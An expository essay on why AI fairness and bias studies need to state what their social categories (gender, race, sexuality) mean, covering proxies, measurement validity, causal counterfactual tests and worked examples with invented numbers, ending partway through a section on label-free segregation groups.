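# Stating what social categories mean in AI fairness research

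## What it means to define a social category in a fairness study

A fairness study, also called a bias study, tests whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. Researchers run a model on data that include some indicator of group membership, then compare its errors or outputs across groups. The variable that records group membership is called the protected attribute. The name comes from discrimination law, which in the United States protects characteristics such as race, religion, sex, age and disability. Andrus and Villeneuve observed in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that almost every proposed fairness method needs such a variable, and that researchers mostly treat it as a column in a dataset, without much thought about what it captures. But a column headed "gender" or "race" can stand for several things, and the meaning of a fairness score depends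 on which one it stands for.

### How a fairness test compares groups

Take a toxicity classifier, a program that scores online comments for how likely they are to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. When it flags a harmless comment as toxic, that is a false positive. The false positive rate for a group g is the share of the group's harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags:

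FPR(g) = FP(g) / (FP(g) + TN(g))

FP is the number of harmless comments the classifier flagged, and TN, the true negatives, is the number of harmless comments it let through. The false positive rate gap is the difference between two groups' rates. Suppose the classifier flags 120 of 1,000 harmless comments that mention gay people and 30 of 1,000 harmless comments that mention straight people. The rates are 12% and 3%, so the gap is 9 percentage points. The calculation leaves out toxic comments, so a classifier can have a small gap and still miss far more abuse of one group than of the other.

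The numbers in this example are invented, but a real model has had this problem. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work on a toxicity model with a high false positive rate on comments containing words such as "gay". Those words had appeared relatively often in the training comments labeled toxic.

Someone has to sort the comments into groups before anyone can calculate the gap between those groups. Sorting them differently can change the gap, even when the classifier is the same.

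### Four choices behind a group label

Researchers make four decisions when they sort people or texts into social categories, whether or not their paper mentions these decisions. They define a concept (what sexuality is, for example), list the categories, set a rule for assigning each person or text to a category, and choose a proxy, the observable data that stand in for the category. In *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, Gautam (2025) distinguishes conceptualisation (defining an abstract concept) from operationalisation (building empirical measures of it, such as datasets and metrics). The last three decisions belong to operationalisation. A study's theorisation is its account of the concept, including what makes someone a member of a group.

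Garg and colleagues ran what looks like a very clean test for bias, changing only one word in a sentence. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic. When they replaced "gay" with "straight", the figure fell to 2%.

Even so, the test depends on what "gay" and "straight" mean. These words describe sexuality, which can mean whom a person is attracted to, whom they have sex or relationships with, or what they call themselves. These can differ, since a man may sleep with men and never describe himself as gay. Hobbs (2025) writes in *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research* that the idea of sexuality as an identity, rather than a tendency in behaviour, took hold in popular culture only in the early twentieth century. Alfred Kinsey's scale of 1948 then treated sexuality as a variable mixture of homosexual and heterosexual urges. The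 test sentence more or less defaults to identity, because the word it uses names an identity.

Swapping between two words also treats sexuality as having only two values, which leaves out bisexual and asexual people. Garg and colleagues used a longer list of 50 identity terms from earlier research, but their results still cannot include any group missing from that list.

A definition also needs a rule for deciding what belongs to the category. For people, Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish self-identification, where people choose from a set of options, from ascription, where annotators decide from a photograph or a text, and from inference, where a statistical model guesses from other data. Self-identification probably gives the most accurate labels but also the most gaps, since many people decline to answer. Ascription fills the gaps less accurately, and it doesn't work for some attributes,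 such as sexuality, which an annotator cannot tell from a face. The swap test avoids these problems because its rule applies to sentences, so a sentence falls under "gay" if it contains the word. Garg and colleagues are explicit that they change words "rather than the actual identities of individuals".

The proxy in this test is the word itself, which creates two problems. First, people use "gay" as an insult in internet forums but do not use "straight" that way, so Garg and colleagues accept that "That's so gay" may deserve a higher toxicity score than "That's so straight". They call such pairs asymmetric, and to limit the problem they concentrate on comments that human raters had judged harmless. Second, speakers seldom mention heterosexuality because listeners assume it; linguists call such a category unmarked. Hobbs, drawing on earlier criticism by Blodgett and colleagues, points out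 that a sentence like "I am a straight man" probably appears so rarely in a classifier's training data that its score may be unreliable.

The 98 and the 2 show that this classifier reacted very differently to two words in a sentence where neither word should count against anyone. That is a serious fault in a moderation tool, and recognizing it doesn't require a theory of sexuality. The claim that the tool is biased against gay people is broader. It includes gay users who never write the word, and perhaps bisexual users too, and it depends on all four choices.

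The choices also limit one another. Institutions in the United States often estimate a person's race from surname and postcode, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Andrus and Villeneuve note that the method relies on census data and so can return only census categories. A researcher who chooses this proxy cannot then separate Pacific Islanders from Asian Americans.

### Gender and race also have several meanings

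"Gender" in a paper may mean sex characteristics such as anatomy, chromosomes and hormones. It may also mean social gender, the roles and traits that a society expects of women and men; many writers would add a person's own sense of being a woman, a man or neither. In research on language, it may mean a property of words. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) studies how software works out which words refer to the same person, and it divides the gender of words further. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes for agreement, as in German, where *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, so "son" is masculine even in "Every son loves his parents", which is about no particular son. Referential gender appears when a speaker refers to an actual person as "she" or "he".

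Cao and Daumé show how easily different senses of gender are confused. On hearing "My cousin is a librarian", many people infer that the cousin is a woman. Nothing in the sentence marks gender, so the inference comes from social expectation. Pronouns don't settle a person's gender either, since some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. A study that counts pronouns measures pronoun use, and researchers can draw conclusions about women and men from it only if they also assume that pronouns match gender.

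*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) adapts a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth. The scheme pairs each meaning of race with how researchers usually measure it and which questions it suits.

| Meaning of race | Usual measurement | Example of a question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: how people describe themselves in their own words | Open-ended question | Voting, social networks |
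| Self-classification: the box a person ticks | Question with fixed options | Disease rates, population change |
| Observed race: what others take a person to be | Classification by an interviewer | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race: what people believe others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype: physical appearance | Skin colour, hair texture, facial features | Discrimination, segregation |

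The same person can belong to different categories under different definitions. A shop guard who follows a customer around reacts to the race he sees, so a study of that behaviour that relies on self-reported race will miss cases where the customer reports a different one.

Hanna and colleagues leave ancestry out of the scheme because geneticists and biomedical researchers have objected to "race" as a name for genetic descent. In philosophy, however, Byrne's *The Female of the Species* (2022) sets out a view that does use ancestry. On this view, race is biological in a broad sense, and being white roughly means being descended from the people who moved out of Africa and into Europe. An official record may contain almost any of these things. Police files may hold what the person said, what an officer saw, or what another agency had already written down. Hanna and colleagues report a sociologist's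 observation that one individual's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

### Rival views of what the categories are

People also disagree about what kind of thing gender or race is. In *The Misgendering Machines*, a study of software that guesses gender from photographs, Keyes (2018) describes the folk model of gender, the everyday view in much of the West. On this view, everyone is either a man or a woman, nobody can change from one to the other, and bodily sex determines which one a person is. Cao and Daumé add an assumption that matters for language technology, that gendered words match these two categories perfectly. Keyes rejects the model because some people are intersex, with bodies that do not meet the usual criteria for either sex, and transgender people have a gender that differs from the sex they were assigned at birth. Keyes also cites sociologists who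 found that people judge one another's gender by posture, dress and voice, then use the body to justify that judgment.

The philosopher Judith Butler offered the best-known alternative. In *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, Butler (1988) argued that gender is an identity "instituted through a stylized repetition of acts". People repeatedly dress, move and speak in gendered ways, which creates the impression of a fixed gender underneath. Under this theory, called performativity, people do not choose their gender freely, because "those who fail to do their gender right are regularly punished". Butler accepted that bodies exist but argued that they get their social meaning from history and convention. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) describe gender in this view as what one does rather than what one is.

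If gender is performative, researchers can ask what gender people perceive in something with no body, a question that makes little sense on the folk model. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 people chat with language models whose instructions ranged from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Participants knew they were talking to a machine and still found gender in its wording, warmth and interests. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", they rated the models 2.73 on average on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint.

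How a study defines a social category can determine whether a result counts as bias. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, gave 16 language models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured how probable each model found endings such as "a man", "a woman" or "nonbinary". Most of the models tied gender words to sex characteristics, and the larger models did so more strongly. Hafner and colleagues draw on Judith Butler's theory of gender and count this as a harm. Someone who thinks that being a man or a woman is a matter of sex could conclude from the same probabilities that the larger models had learned more about the world.

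The philosopher Alex Byrne defends that last position in *Are women adult human females?* (2020). He answers yes, against what he describes as the orthodox view among philosophers, that "woman" is a social category like "widow" or "police officer". Dembroff's reply, *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender* (2020), criticizes both his assumptions and his method. A related view, about data, is that sex is a biological fact and researchers should record it as one. In a review commissioned by the British government, the *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, the sociologist Alice Sullivan recommended that any question about sex should by default ask for sex at birth, with "male" and "female" as the possible answers, as Times Higher Education reported in *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (2025).

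Sullivan treats sex and gender identity as distinct and wants public bodies to collect both, whereas the folk model merges sex and gender. Personnel Today quoted her as saying that "acknowledging sex does not erase gender identity or vice versa". Critics object to the two-value model of sex itself. In February 2026, researchers at Glasgow published a response warning that the proposals could damage both research quality and the rights of transgender people, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations*. In the United States, the National Academies recommended in 2022 that researchers collect gender identity by default, rather than biological sex, as Mithani (2022) reported.

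The main alternative to the everyday view of race as a natural trait is racialisation, the social process by which people come to be seen and treated as members of a race. Hanna and colleagues take their version from the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who hold that race is socially made and has real effects. American citizenship law illustrates the process. An act of 1790 restricted naturalisation to free white persons, so applicants had to argue in court that they were white. Until 1952, lawyers could cite Iranians as an example of people who were white or of people who were not, and what a court might decide about them changed from case to case although their ancestry did not. On this view, a fairness study that treats race as a fixed property of individuals leaves out the institutions that gave the label its consequences.

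### Unstated definitions and wrong ones

A study can fail to state what its categories mean, or it can define them wrongly. Many papers have the first problem, including a majority of those that Devinney and colleagues and Hobbs surveyed. Both surveys call a paper underspecified when it gives no definition but its methods imply one. For example, a paper that compares only "he" with "she" implies that gender has two values. The surveys call a paper undefined when even its methods do not reveal what the category was.

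A stated definition can still be a poor one. Hobbs quotes a 2019 paper in which Sheng and colleagues limit sexual orientation to "gay" and "straight" to allow a deeper analysis, while acknowledging that two classes do not represent real-world diversity. Hobbs thinks this badly oversimplifies, but readers can side with either view because the paper states its choice. A statement can also be partial. Garg and colleagues set out their rule and their proxy exactly but do not explain what sexuality is. The rule and proxy may well be enough for a claim about how a classifier reacts to words.

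An unstated definition may still be suitable. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for Black and white defendants using records from Broward County, Florida. Those records may contain the race that officers observed, which is arguably the right meaning for a study of discrimination in criminal justice, or the race that defendants reported on a form. Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the county had classified people, and he did not know.

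## Arguments from measurement and causation

ProPublica's journalists could conclude, without defining race, that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. There are still two arguments for defining social categories. The first comes from the theory of measurement and applies to any comparison between groups. The second comes from the theory of causation and applies to tests in which a researcher changes a person's group, usually on paper, and checks whether the outcome changes.

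### The measurement argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Each rate in a group gap is an average over the people whom the researcher placed in that group.
2. Placing the same people differently can change the gap, even if the system's predictions stay the same.
3. A reader who does not know how the researcher placed people cannot tell which of these gaps a paper reports, or whether two papers report the same one.

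If all three hold, nobody can interpret or compare a group gap until the researcher defines the grouping.

Take an invented classifier that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly flags 400 of 1,000 Black people (40%), 150 of 1,000 white people (15%) and 115 of 500 Hispanic people (23%). A researcher could report any of these gaps:

| Comparison | False positive rates | Gap |
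|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 40% and 15% | 25 points |
| Black and non-Black | 40% and 17.7% | 22.3 points |
| Non-white and white | 34.3% and 15% | 19.3 points |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 23% and 27.5% | 4.5 points, in favour of Hispanic people |

The classifier's predictions are the same in every row. A court that rejects any tool with a gap above 20 points would reject this classifier if it compared Black people with white people, but accept it if it compared white people with non-white people. Hispanic people fare 8 points worse than white people, yet they seem to fare better than non-Hispanic people because the non-Hispanic group includes Black people, whom the classifier flags most.

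Group sizes matter too, since the rate for a merged group is a weighted average. If n is the number of people in each group who did not reoffend, then:

FPR(non-white) = (n(Black) × FPR(Black) + n(Hispanic) × FPR(Hispanic)) / (n(Black) + n(Hispanic))

If the city had 2,000 Hispanic people instead of 500 and their rate stayed at 23%, the non-white rate would fall to 28.7% and the gap to 13.7 points. The classifier would look fairer even though it treated each of the three groups exactly as before.

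Even the term "Black/white gap" does not specify who is counted in each group. Suppose a county's forms have no Hispanic box and clerks record Hispanic people as white. The recorded white rate is then 265 of 1,500, and a researcher using those records would report a Black/white gap of 22.3 points. In a county with the same people and predictions but a form that includes a Hispanic box, the reported gap would be 25 points.

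The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is a little too strong. Black people have the highest error rate of the three groups, so they have the higher rate in both comparisons that treat them as a separate group. A reader who only wants to know whether the classifier wrongly flags Black people more often than others could learn that from a paper with a vague definition, but could not trust the size of the gap or compare it with another study's.

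The example also shows that one needs only a list of categories and a rule for applying it. Clerks could use both without having any view about what race is.

### Measuring a contested concept

The case for stating the concept as well comes from the social sciences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use "construct" for an abstraction that cannot be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income, and that step always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

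In one case, several models used the cost of care as a proxy for need when selecting patients for American healthcare programmes intended for those with the greatest needs. Black patients with the same needs had lower costs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Someone had to distinguish need from cost to find this error.

Jacobs and Wallach treat race and gender as constructs, and call them "essentially contested" because people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Researchers therefore also have to measure group membership, and they can measure it badly.

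A reliable measurement gives similar results when someone repeats it, provided the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whom a scoring model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Race labels can be unreliable too. In the invented example, if clerks record a random tenth of Black people as white and a random tenth of white people as Black, the recorded rates become 37.5% and 17.5%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 20. Errors that aren't random may instead widen the gap, for instance if clerks more readily write "Black" for people with long arrest records, whom the classifier also tends to flag.

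A reliable measurement can still capture the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept researchers say it does. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which would apply roughly as follows to a race column that police officers filled in.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Officer-recorded race |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A record with no Hispanic people in a largely Hispanic town does not |
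| Content | Does the measurement capture the concept, on a stated understanding of it? | It suits race as officers see it better than race as people describe themselves |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measurements of the concept? | It should largely match what other observers record |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Officers may partly be recording clothes or neighbourhood |
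| Predictive | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | It should help predict who reports that others treat them as Black |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out well-supported claims about the concept? | It should reproduce known racial differences in police stops |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A group with no box on the form drops out of later audits |

Researchers can't start most of these checks until they know which meaning of race the column is supposed to capture, because the same column could measure observed race well and racial identity badly. The checks therefore give a reason to state a concept as well as a rule, which the regrouping arithmetic could not do.

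The framework is still in use, for example in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies it to language models that researchers use to judge other systems' output. But *Measurement and Fairness* is somewhat indirect evidence about group labels, because its detailed cases concern what a system predicts, such as need, risk or teaching quality, and it gives race and gender only one short section. Its argument applies to group labels by analogy, which seems sound because a column for race in a dataset involves the same kind of assumptions as a risk score.

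Defining race would not fix every problem in the invented example either. "Did not reoffend" is also a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. People therefore count as not reoffending if the police did not arrest them again in that time. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, comparing the rates means comparing different kinds of people, however carefully anyone defines the groups.

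### Changing the group and holding all else fixed

Measuring a gap between groups does not show why the gap exists. Many researchers therefore prefer a counterfactual test, in which they change a person's group, hold all else fixed and see whether the outcome changes. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give a famous example in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

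Testing for discrimination by changing a person's social category and keeping all else the same requires deciding what "all else" includes. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. To test for sex discrimination, we imagine that the employee is a woman and keep everything else the same. If she is still married to a man, she keeps her job, so the test finds sex discrimination. If she is still in a same-sex marriage, the employer fires her too, and the test finds none. Which comparison is right depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law protects sex, not on further facts about the employee.

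Set out in steps, the causal argument is this:

1. A counterfactual test counts an outcome as discriminatory if it would have been different had the person's group, and nothing else, been different.
2. Whoever runs the test must therefore decide which features belong to the group and which count as everything else.
3. Where that line falls depends on what the category consists of.

So the result has no definite meaning until the researcher says what the category consists of.

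Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, take the argument further. They reopen a textbook case from the 1970s, when Berkeley's graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a leading theory of causal diagrams, draws sex as affecting admission along two paths, one direct and one through the choice of department. Discrimination, on this account, is the direct effect. One way to calculate it for a department d is:

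P(admitted | do(sex = male, department = d)) − P(admitted | do(sex = female, department = d))

The symbol "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of observing people who happen to have it. The calculation requires the diagram to be modular, meaning that someone could in principle alter one path without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. A cause comes before its effect, as a thrown rock comes before a broken window, whereas a constituent is part of what makes a thing what it is, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule. If someone wanted to measure the effect of being Catholic on some outcome and controlled for Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and the authority of the Pope, it is not clear what would be left to have an effect. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to a Saturday synagogue service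 instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Anyone who uses a modular diagram assumes that its meaning would stay the same.

They think sex is similar. In a society that treats mathematics as a male subject, part of what it means to be a woman is that others expect her to study something else. A researcher who holds department fixed then removes part of the category whose effect the test was supposed to find.

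Not everyone will accept that sex is a social status of this kind, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence is beyond their paper. Instead, they argue from why people worry about sex discrimination. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be unkind and irrational, but this would not belong with sex discrimination unless earlobes also shaped people's careers and how others saw them. So a category that raises the same worry as sex must consist of more than a bodily trait.

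This doesn't quite follow. One could hold that sex is a bodily trait and that discrimination by sex is especially serious because of how societies have treated people with that trait. The wrong would then depend on a history that isn't part of the category. Someone with that view, such as Byrne, can treat department choice as separate from sex and hold it fixed, but a reader needs to know that the researcher did so for this reason. The modest conclusion, that the researcher has to say what the category consists of, therefore holds even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are wrong about sex.

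### Studying one component at a time

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also reject the idea of race as a fixed essence, but they reply that researchers can treat it as a bundle of elements and study these separately. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. A researcher might expose employers to a racial cue such as a name, or compare people within one racial group who differ in a single element.

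This avoids a problem in most studies of race as a cause. A person has a race from birth, so almost anything a researcher might hold fixed, such as schooling or income, could already be a result of race. An element that changes later in life is easier to isolate. Wasow and Sen (2025) call this a partial solution in their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. They also quote a study whose result would have been lost if it had called both skin tone and ethnoracial category "race". Skin tone explained more economic variation in Haiti than ethnoracial categories did, while the categories played a larger role in Guatemala.

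Breaking race into components still requires a definition, because someone has to decide which components belong in the bundle. As Mossé and colleagues summarise the proposal, racial discrimination occurs if any constituent of race causes worse treatment. If socioeconomic status is a constituent, a bank that turns down poor applicants of every race would seem to be discriminating by race. That might be an insight into lending, or it might mean that the bundle includes too much. Weinberger makes the related complaint that Sen and Wasow say little about how the components relate to the bundle.

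He thinks a name on a résumé is better described as a signal of race than as a part of it. The experimenter changes the name to one the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth certificates and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. Dropping those names makes sense only if the experiment is about race as employers perceive it.

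Weinberger also denies that social construction rules out counterfactual tests. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which ordinary people step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. Weinberger argues that giving a commoner a cape can show whether people defer to Royals, though not why Royals have their status. This seems right, and it limits the stronger claim against causal models. A test can detect unequal treatment without explaining the social order behind it, provided the researcher says which signal stands for which status.

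The 2025 paper by Mossé and colleagues offers a more formal way out. They trace the trouble to an assumption that all the variables must sit in one model at a single level of detail. Imagine a bird that has learned to peck at red objects and now pecks at a crimson one. It pecks because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody would try to change the redness while holding the crimson fixed, since red is just a coarser description of the same colour. A function that they call an alignment, written τ, translates fine descriptions into coarse ones, so that crimson and scarlet become red while cyan and turquoise become blue. The coarse model is sound if these two routes give the same answer:

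- change crimson to cyan, see what the bird does, then translate the result;
- translate first, then change red to blue and see what the bird does.

Mossé and colleagues propose that race is related to its constituents in the same way. If so, race can cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without changing at least one of its constituents.

This solution requires the researcher to write down the alignment and defend it. Changing someone from Black to white in the coarse model could mean changing a name, a school or a neighbourhood in the detailed one, and these changes may have different effects. Mossé and colleagues accept an alignment as approximately sound if nearly all the individual effects are close to their average. Checking this requires experiments that vary the proxy.

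*Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues for taking no position on whether race is a cause, because studies of race often violate the conditions for inferring causes. Even defenders of causal tests need an account of which features make up race or signal it, and on that point they are closer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann than the dispute suggests.

### Saying what is harmful, and to whom

Saying what a social category is does not settle which differences in treatment are wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, consider prosecutors who decide whether to charge a Black and a white person with identical files. Both files list the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. If prosecutors expect Black people to be in Brownsville and white people to be elsewhere, the same place of arrest makes the Black arrestee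 seem ordinary and the white one out of place, so the prosecutors read identical files differently.

The number of previous arrests raises the same issue. A prosecutor who knows that police arrest Black people more often might see a Black defendant's clean record as more impressive than a white defendant's. Statistics cannot determine whether the prosecutor should act on that. A researcher who controls for previous arrests and calls the remaining difference discrimination has assumed that equal records deserve equal charges. That's a defensible moral view, and the paper should state it.

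Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, applied a broader version of this demand to research on language technology. They read 146 papers on bias, which they believed were all those available before May 2020, and compared each paper's stated motives with its proposed techniques. About 16% gave only vague motives or none, and 32% showed no apparent moral concern, often treating bias as a problem of accuracy. Thirty papers mentioned unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

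Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They found that "racial bias" meant different things in different papers. In some it meant that a model associated African American names with unpleasant words, and in others that a toxicity classifier gave higher scores to tweets with features of African-American English, a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans. The first meaning concerns the people a text mentions, while the second concerns the people who wrote it.

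Asking who suffers the harm can help a researcher choose a definition. If the harm is that a platform deletes people's tweets, the relevant group is everyone who writes in African-American English, whatever their race. If the harm is that the classifier reinforces contempt for Black people, it also affects Black Americans who never use the dialect. The same scores could support either claim, but the researcher would have to define the group differently and gather different further evidence for each.

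The counts show how often papers left their reasoning unstated. They do not show that the papers' results were wrong, because a paper with a vague introduction can still report a careful experiment. Gautam wrote in 2025 that researchers in the field still regularly refer to bias, stereotypes and reasoning without defining them.

### Where a definition can stop

Someone might object that the demand for definitions has no end, because every definition uses words that could also need defining. If "Black" means that an officer ticked "Black" on a form, a critic can ask what the officer understood by the word, then what counts as an officer, and so on.

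A study can end that series once a reader has enough detail to place the same people or texts in the same groups and to judge whether those groups fit the claim. Even height, Jacobs and Wallach's simplest example, requires decisions about shoes and hair, and sitting height may matter more for a wheelchair user. Someone measuring height to design a kitchen should state those decisions but doesn't need to define "shoe", because no plausible dispute about the definition would change how high the worktop should be.

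Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers say which understanding of a contested concept they are using. They find this more practical than requiring a single accepted understanding before anyone measures the concept, as some traditions in the social sciences do. That requirement would prevent anyone from measuring race or fairness.

Researchers can also leave open whether a category is real and whether its official definition is right. In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. People there recognise witches by warts and pointy hats, though officially a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck. The anthropologist can study how people treat supposed witches without believing in witches or accepting the duck test, but she needs to know what people think they are seeing and which cues make them see it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann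 also want her to have a theory of what kind of category witchhood is in that society, which is a somewhat stricter standard than reproducing the assignment. The added requirement is reasonable for a study of how people react to witches, because she can use the theory to decide which reactions to look for. A study that only tests whether a filter blocks the word "witch" could do without the theory.

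In the invented example, a researcher could meet the basic standard in two sentences: "Race is the category that the arresting officer chose from Black, white and Hispanic. We use it because our claim concerns people whom the police regard as Black." A critic might still prefer self-reported race, but would know what to dispute. When the records don't show how race was assigned, as was the case for Larson, the researcher can state this and limit the claim to people whom the county recorded as Black.

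## Arguments from social theory and law, and the case for familiar categories

Hanna and colleagues argue that race is a relation between people that institutions maintain, and that researchers who treat it as a personal attribute, like height, tend to look for the causes of inequality in the wrong place. A researcher can treat race this way even after defining it as the category an arresting officer chose.

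In medicine, researchers who find a disease more often in Black patients and think of race as a natural trait may search for a biological cause and overlook where the patients live or how doctors treat them. Treating a category made by social practice as if it were a fixed natural fact is called reification. Public health researchers increasingly study the effects of racism rather than the effects of race, and biomedical research now has guidance on using racial categories.

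Common fairness formulas rest on the same picture. One of them, demographic parity, requires a system to select members of two groups at the same rate:

P(selected | group 1) = P(selected | group 2)

Swapping the groups leaves the equation unchanged. A lender that approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants misses the target by as much as a lender that does the reverse. Hanna and colleagues object that the equation makes groups interchangeable when their positions in society are not. Someone who thinks lenders should be blind to race will reply that the equation should treat the groups the same way. The objection is also weaker when a researcher reports a gap only to describe it, not to set a target. Hanna and colleagues accept such comparisons, provided the researcher picks the aspect of race that matters for the system under study.

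That proviso can change the numbers. Suppose a landlord rejects 60% of the applicants he takes to be Black and 20% of the rest. He correctly identifies 80% of the applicants who call themselves Black, and wrongly takes 5% of the others to be Black. A study that uses self-reports would show rejection rates of 52% and 22%. Although the self-reports aren't mistaken, this 30-point gap understates the 40-point gap in the landlord's own behaviour.

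### The dilemma about racial categories

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring race, but more carefully. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) doubted that more care would be enough and saw a dilemma for anyone designing a system that allocates loans, jobs or bail.

A system designed without race as an input still learns from a society in which race affects where people live and what they earn. COMPAS did not take race as an input, but its errors still differed by race. Facebook once let advertisers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts that users engaged with. Facebook said this was not race because it had never asked users for their race. ProPublica found that housing advertisers could use the feature to exclude Black, Asian and Hispanic users, which American housing law forbids. Facebook withdrew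 the feature, but researchers then found other ways advertisers could discriminate on the platform.

A designer who includes race in a system, even to equalise outcomes, has to assign every person to a racial category. Benthall and Haynes think this reifies the categories. They describe a cycle in which people and institutions assign bodies to races, and people assigned to different races end up in different neighbourhoods, schools and social circles, with different opportunities and outcomes. The unequal outcomes make the categories look natural, so people and institutions keep using them. In their account, American civil rights law had the same problem, because it could forbid discrimination only by writing down the categories used in segregation.

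The evidence is more direct for one side of the dilemma than for the other. The COMPAS and Facebook cases show that leaving race out does not remove racial differences. The claim that a race column in a fairness study strengthens the belief in races comes from social theory, and Benthall and Haynes call their cycle an over-simplification. One audit of a few thousand records probably adds very little to the effect of school forms and job applications, but a lender's model that scores every applicant in a country by race might add more.

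Researchers also disagree about how unstable racial labels are. Saperstein and Penner (2012) found that Americans' recorded race sometimes changed after they went to prison or received welfare. If so, a race column is partly a result of the inequality that researchers use it to study. Critics attribute the changes to measurement error, though a study in Hungary found that people of mixed descent were more likely to call themselves Roma when they were in economic hardship. Benthall and Haynes recommend that every racial label in a dataset come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. This modest recommendation holds whether or not Saperstein and Penner are right.

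### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

Their more ambitious idea is to let a program find the groups that segregation has produced, without telling it anyone's race. The most basic measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, needs racial labels from the start:

D = ½ × Σ |w(i)/W − b(i)/B|

Here w(i) and b(i) are the numbers of white and Black people in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If 80% of the white residents and 20% of the Black residents live in one of a city's two neighbourhoods, D is 0.6. D would be 0 if both groups were spread across the neighbourhoods in the same way and 1 if they never shared a neighbourhood.

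Benthall and Haynes replace the labels in five steps:

1. For each person, record yes-or-no facts that lead others to assign a race, such as skin colour (perhaps from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Add up these facts for everyone in a neighbourhood and rescale the totals, which gives each neighbourhood a profile.
3. Find the combination of facts on which the profiles differ most. The standard technique for this is principal component analysis.
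4. Score every person on that combination and split people into groups at a cut-off.
5. Use those groups as the protected attribute in an ordinary fairness method.

An invented city with three neighbourhoods shows what comes out.

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income | Parents born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Centre | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| South | 70% | 60% | 30% |

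The neighbourhoods differ most in skin colour, somewhat less in income and not at all in where people's parents were born. The analysis therefore gives dark skin a weight of 0.83, low income 0.55 and foreign-born parents 0. A poor person with dark skin scores about 1.4, a richer one 0.83, and a poor person with light skin 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.7, the protected group is everyone with dark skin. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 adds poor people with light skin, and raising it to 1 leaves only poor people with dark skin.

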